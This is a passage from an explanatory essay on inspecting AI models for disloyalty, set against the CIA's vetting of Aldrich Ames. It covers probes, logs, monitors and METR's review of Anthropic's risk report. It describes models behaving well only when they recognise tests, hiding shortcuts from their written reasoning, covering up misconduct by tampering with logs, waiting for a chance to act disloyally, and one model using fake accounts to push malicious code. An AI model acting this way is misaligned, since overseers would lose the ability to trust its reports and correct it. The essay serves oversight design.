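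Ames's examiner accepted a plausible explanation in 1986, but Järviniemi and colleagues checked the model's explanation. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

Good behaviour in a test needs scrutiny. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have realised they were being tested. Only better training would justify more trust. A company that wants to release a model has a commercial reason to prefer that explanation, so someone else should probably decide which one is right.

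### What inspectors can do with a model but not with a person

Inspectors can record all of a model's activations and start each test with a fresh copy. Unlike Ames at his 1991 polygraph, a fresh copy doesn't remember an earlier inspection unless its developers include information about it in the model's training or instructions. Nanda suggests asking many copies the same question, without letting them communicate, and looking for inconsistencies, as detectives do with suspects in separate rooms.

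Testing two copies of an AI system on the same text tells inspectors little more than testing one, because the copies' activations will be practically identical, and so will a probe's scores. Inspectors learn more by varying the situation, although the results will still not be fully independent.

Researchers can also change a model's activations and repeat a test, which could help show whether the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) cites Anthropic's work on test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where this simple technique worked better than more complicated ones. But the altered model is not quite the one customers will use, so its behaviour is indirect evidence of how their model will behave.

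Companies can also test an inspection on models with planted flaws. Amodei describes an exercise at Anthropic in which more than one team found such a flaw, some with help from interpretability tools. If a company repeated the exercise with many flawed models and many normal ones, it could estimate how often its inspectors miss a flaw or report one that isn't there. Still, a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that nobody intended.

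A model also can't change sides in quite the way Ames did, 23 years after the CIA first vetted him. After training, a version stays the same until someone trains it further, although its instructions and circumstances change. An inspection should therefore count only for the version that passed. In the discussion of Nanda's post, one reader worried that future models may keep learning while they work, which could quickly make any inspection outdated.

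The most worrying difference is that copies of a model share its flaws. Suppose a company uses 10,000 copies of one model in place of the 10,000 employees in the National Research Council's example. After a strict polygraph, two spies remain among the 8,394 employees who passed. After the model passes a strict inspection, there is a 94 percent chance that none of the copies is disloyal and a 6 percent chance that all of them are. The inquiry into Ames's money began when a loyal colleague reported him, but a copy of a disloyal model could not be relied on to report the other copies. The company should therefore have people or a different model check the work.

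The all-or-nothing calculation assumes that a disloyal model is disloyal everywhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also considers models that misbehave only in certain contexts. Not every copy of such a model would misbehave at once, but an inspection could easily miss the problem if it never created a context that triggers the misbehavior.

### Training that changes the signal

Unlike spy agencies, AI companies train the subjects they inspect, and the training can make an inspection less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

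Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have overestimated how much it had improved. An agency could make the same mistake with people. If it dismissed everyone who admitted a minor violation during a polygraph, it would soon hear fewer admissions, whether or not its staff committed fewer violations. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

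The accident involved written reasoning, so it doesn't prove that training would affect activations in the same way. Amodei was already worried about this in 2025, when he compared interpretability to exam questions that students haven't seen. If a company trains a model to get good scores from a probe, the scores may improve without the model becoming more honest, and the company loses its independent check. He advised against this kind of training for models that a company plans to release.

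Amodei also warned against using inspection results too often to guide changes in training. Suppose a company's training method always produces disloyal models, and each version has an independent 20 percent chance of passing the inspection. If the company retrains after every failure and tries up to ten versions, the chance that one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. A method that always produces loyal models would almost certainly produce a pass too. If the company initially saw a 20 percent chance that its method produced disloyal models, a pass within ten attempts would lower that estimate only to about 18 percent.

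A company that reports that its AI system passed an inspection should also report any earlier failures. The CIA's official record of Ames's 1991 polygraph omitted the failures that came before his pass.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies have not so far asked the public to accept a scan as proof of loyalty. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

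Anthropic based its argument only partly on an assessment of the finished models. It also cited its experience with earlier models, its deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, and how it had trained the current ones. It argued that the models were probably not very good at acting covertly, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considered. One limitation it listed was that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

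METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

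Their reasoning resembles trusting a new employee because he doesn't yet know any important secrets. That may be sensible, but his ignorance is little evidence of loyalty, and it stops being a good reason to trust him once he gets a more sensitive job. AI companies keep making their models more capable, so they can't rely on this reason for long.

The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

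Outsiders may see even less of the evidence in future reviews. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the speed of AI research. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. This may be a good reason, but readers can't check that evidence in full, much as they couldn't check the classified research that the CIA cited on the polygraph's accuracy.

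Giving inspectors more access would not settle what they should measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science is not yet advanced enough to support the audits of AI companies that people are discussing. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the existing tests.

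### What could play the part of Ames's bank records

Ames's bank records were better evidence than his polygraph charts because they described particular events, contradicted his story and were out of his reach. AI agents can leave similar records of the files they open, the programs they run and the computers they contact. A company can compare these logs with what an agent reports about its work, although a mismatch might be an honest mistake:

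| What the agent reports | What could check it |
|---|---|
| The program passed every test | The testing software's own output |
| It changed only two files | The project's version history |
| It did not use the internet | Traffic logs kept by the network |
| It used only the account assigned to it | Login records from the other systems |

In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026), David Rein of METR writes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning, which made the misconduct much easier to notice. He warns that such records help only if the agent can't interfere with them. Ames's bank statements, likewise, would have been worthless as evidence if he could have edited them. Rein wants companies to protect the recording systems as critical security equipment.

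Some of this evidence is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Companies that rely heavily on models' written reasoning would lose the most if models wrote less of it down. Even then, a network log would still record that an agent had contacted another computer.

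Monitoring logs can also produce too many alarms. Suppose a monitor reads a million answers, ten of them deceptive, and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the honest ones. Even if it catches all ten lies, staff will face about 10,010 alarms, and only about one in 1,000 will be real. A monitor with an accuracy index of 0.90 and the same false alarm rate would catch only about three of the ten lies.

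Anthropic faced a similar problem when it searched for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found four incidents, all of them already known.

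No human staff could have read 9.2 million transcripts, so the search needed a model to do the second stage. The first stage also helped because it looked for something definite. A web address in a transcript is a better starting point for an inquiry than a high deception score, because a reviewer can see what the model in the transcript did with the address.

The search had weaknesses too. Anthropic was using Claude to check Claude, so the checker could have shared a flaw with the model it was checking. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the incidents, because it missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap while gathering material for METR.

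Logs can't show what a model would do in a situation it hasn't encountered. A model that is waiting for a better opportunity to act disloyally may leave no evidence of this in its logs. A reliable way to read a model's internals would be most valuable in this case.

### What an inspection can justify

*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that AISI published in May 2026, divides oversight into audits before a model's release, monitoring while it works, and investigation after something goes wrong. Certifying a model would mean relying on the audit and neglecting the other two. An inspection can still justify several more modest decisions.

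A company could delay a release when a model fails an inspection, and investigate before training it again. It could use high probe scores to choose which transcripts people read first. It could also compare two versions of a model and find out why one scores worse. These uses can tolerate a fairly high error rate, as long as someone follows up on the result and nobody treats a low score as clearance.

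A pass can also justify giving a model some access, depending on how much harm the model could do. Suppose a job is worth $100,000 to a company, and a disloyal model in that job would cause $1 million of damage. If the model has a 20 percent chance of being disloyal, the expected loss is $200,000, so the company should not use it. A pass at the strict setting lowers the expected loss to about $56,000, which is less than the job is worth, so using the model becomes worth the risk.

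If a disloyal model could instead cause $1 billion of damage, the expected loss after the same pass would be about $56 million. The company would do better to limit what the model can access, as "need to know" was supposed to do at the CIA, and to require a person's approval for irreversible actions. If those limits kept the possible damage to $1 million, the same pass would again justify using the model.
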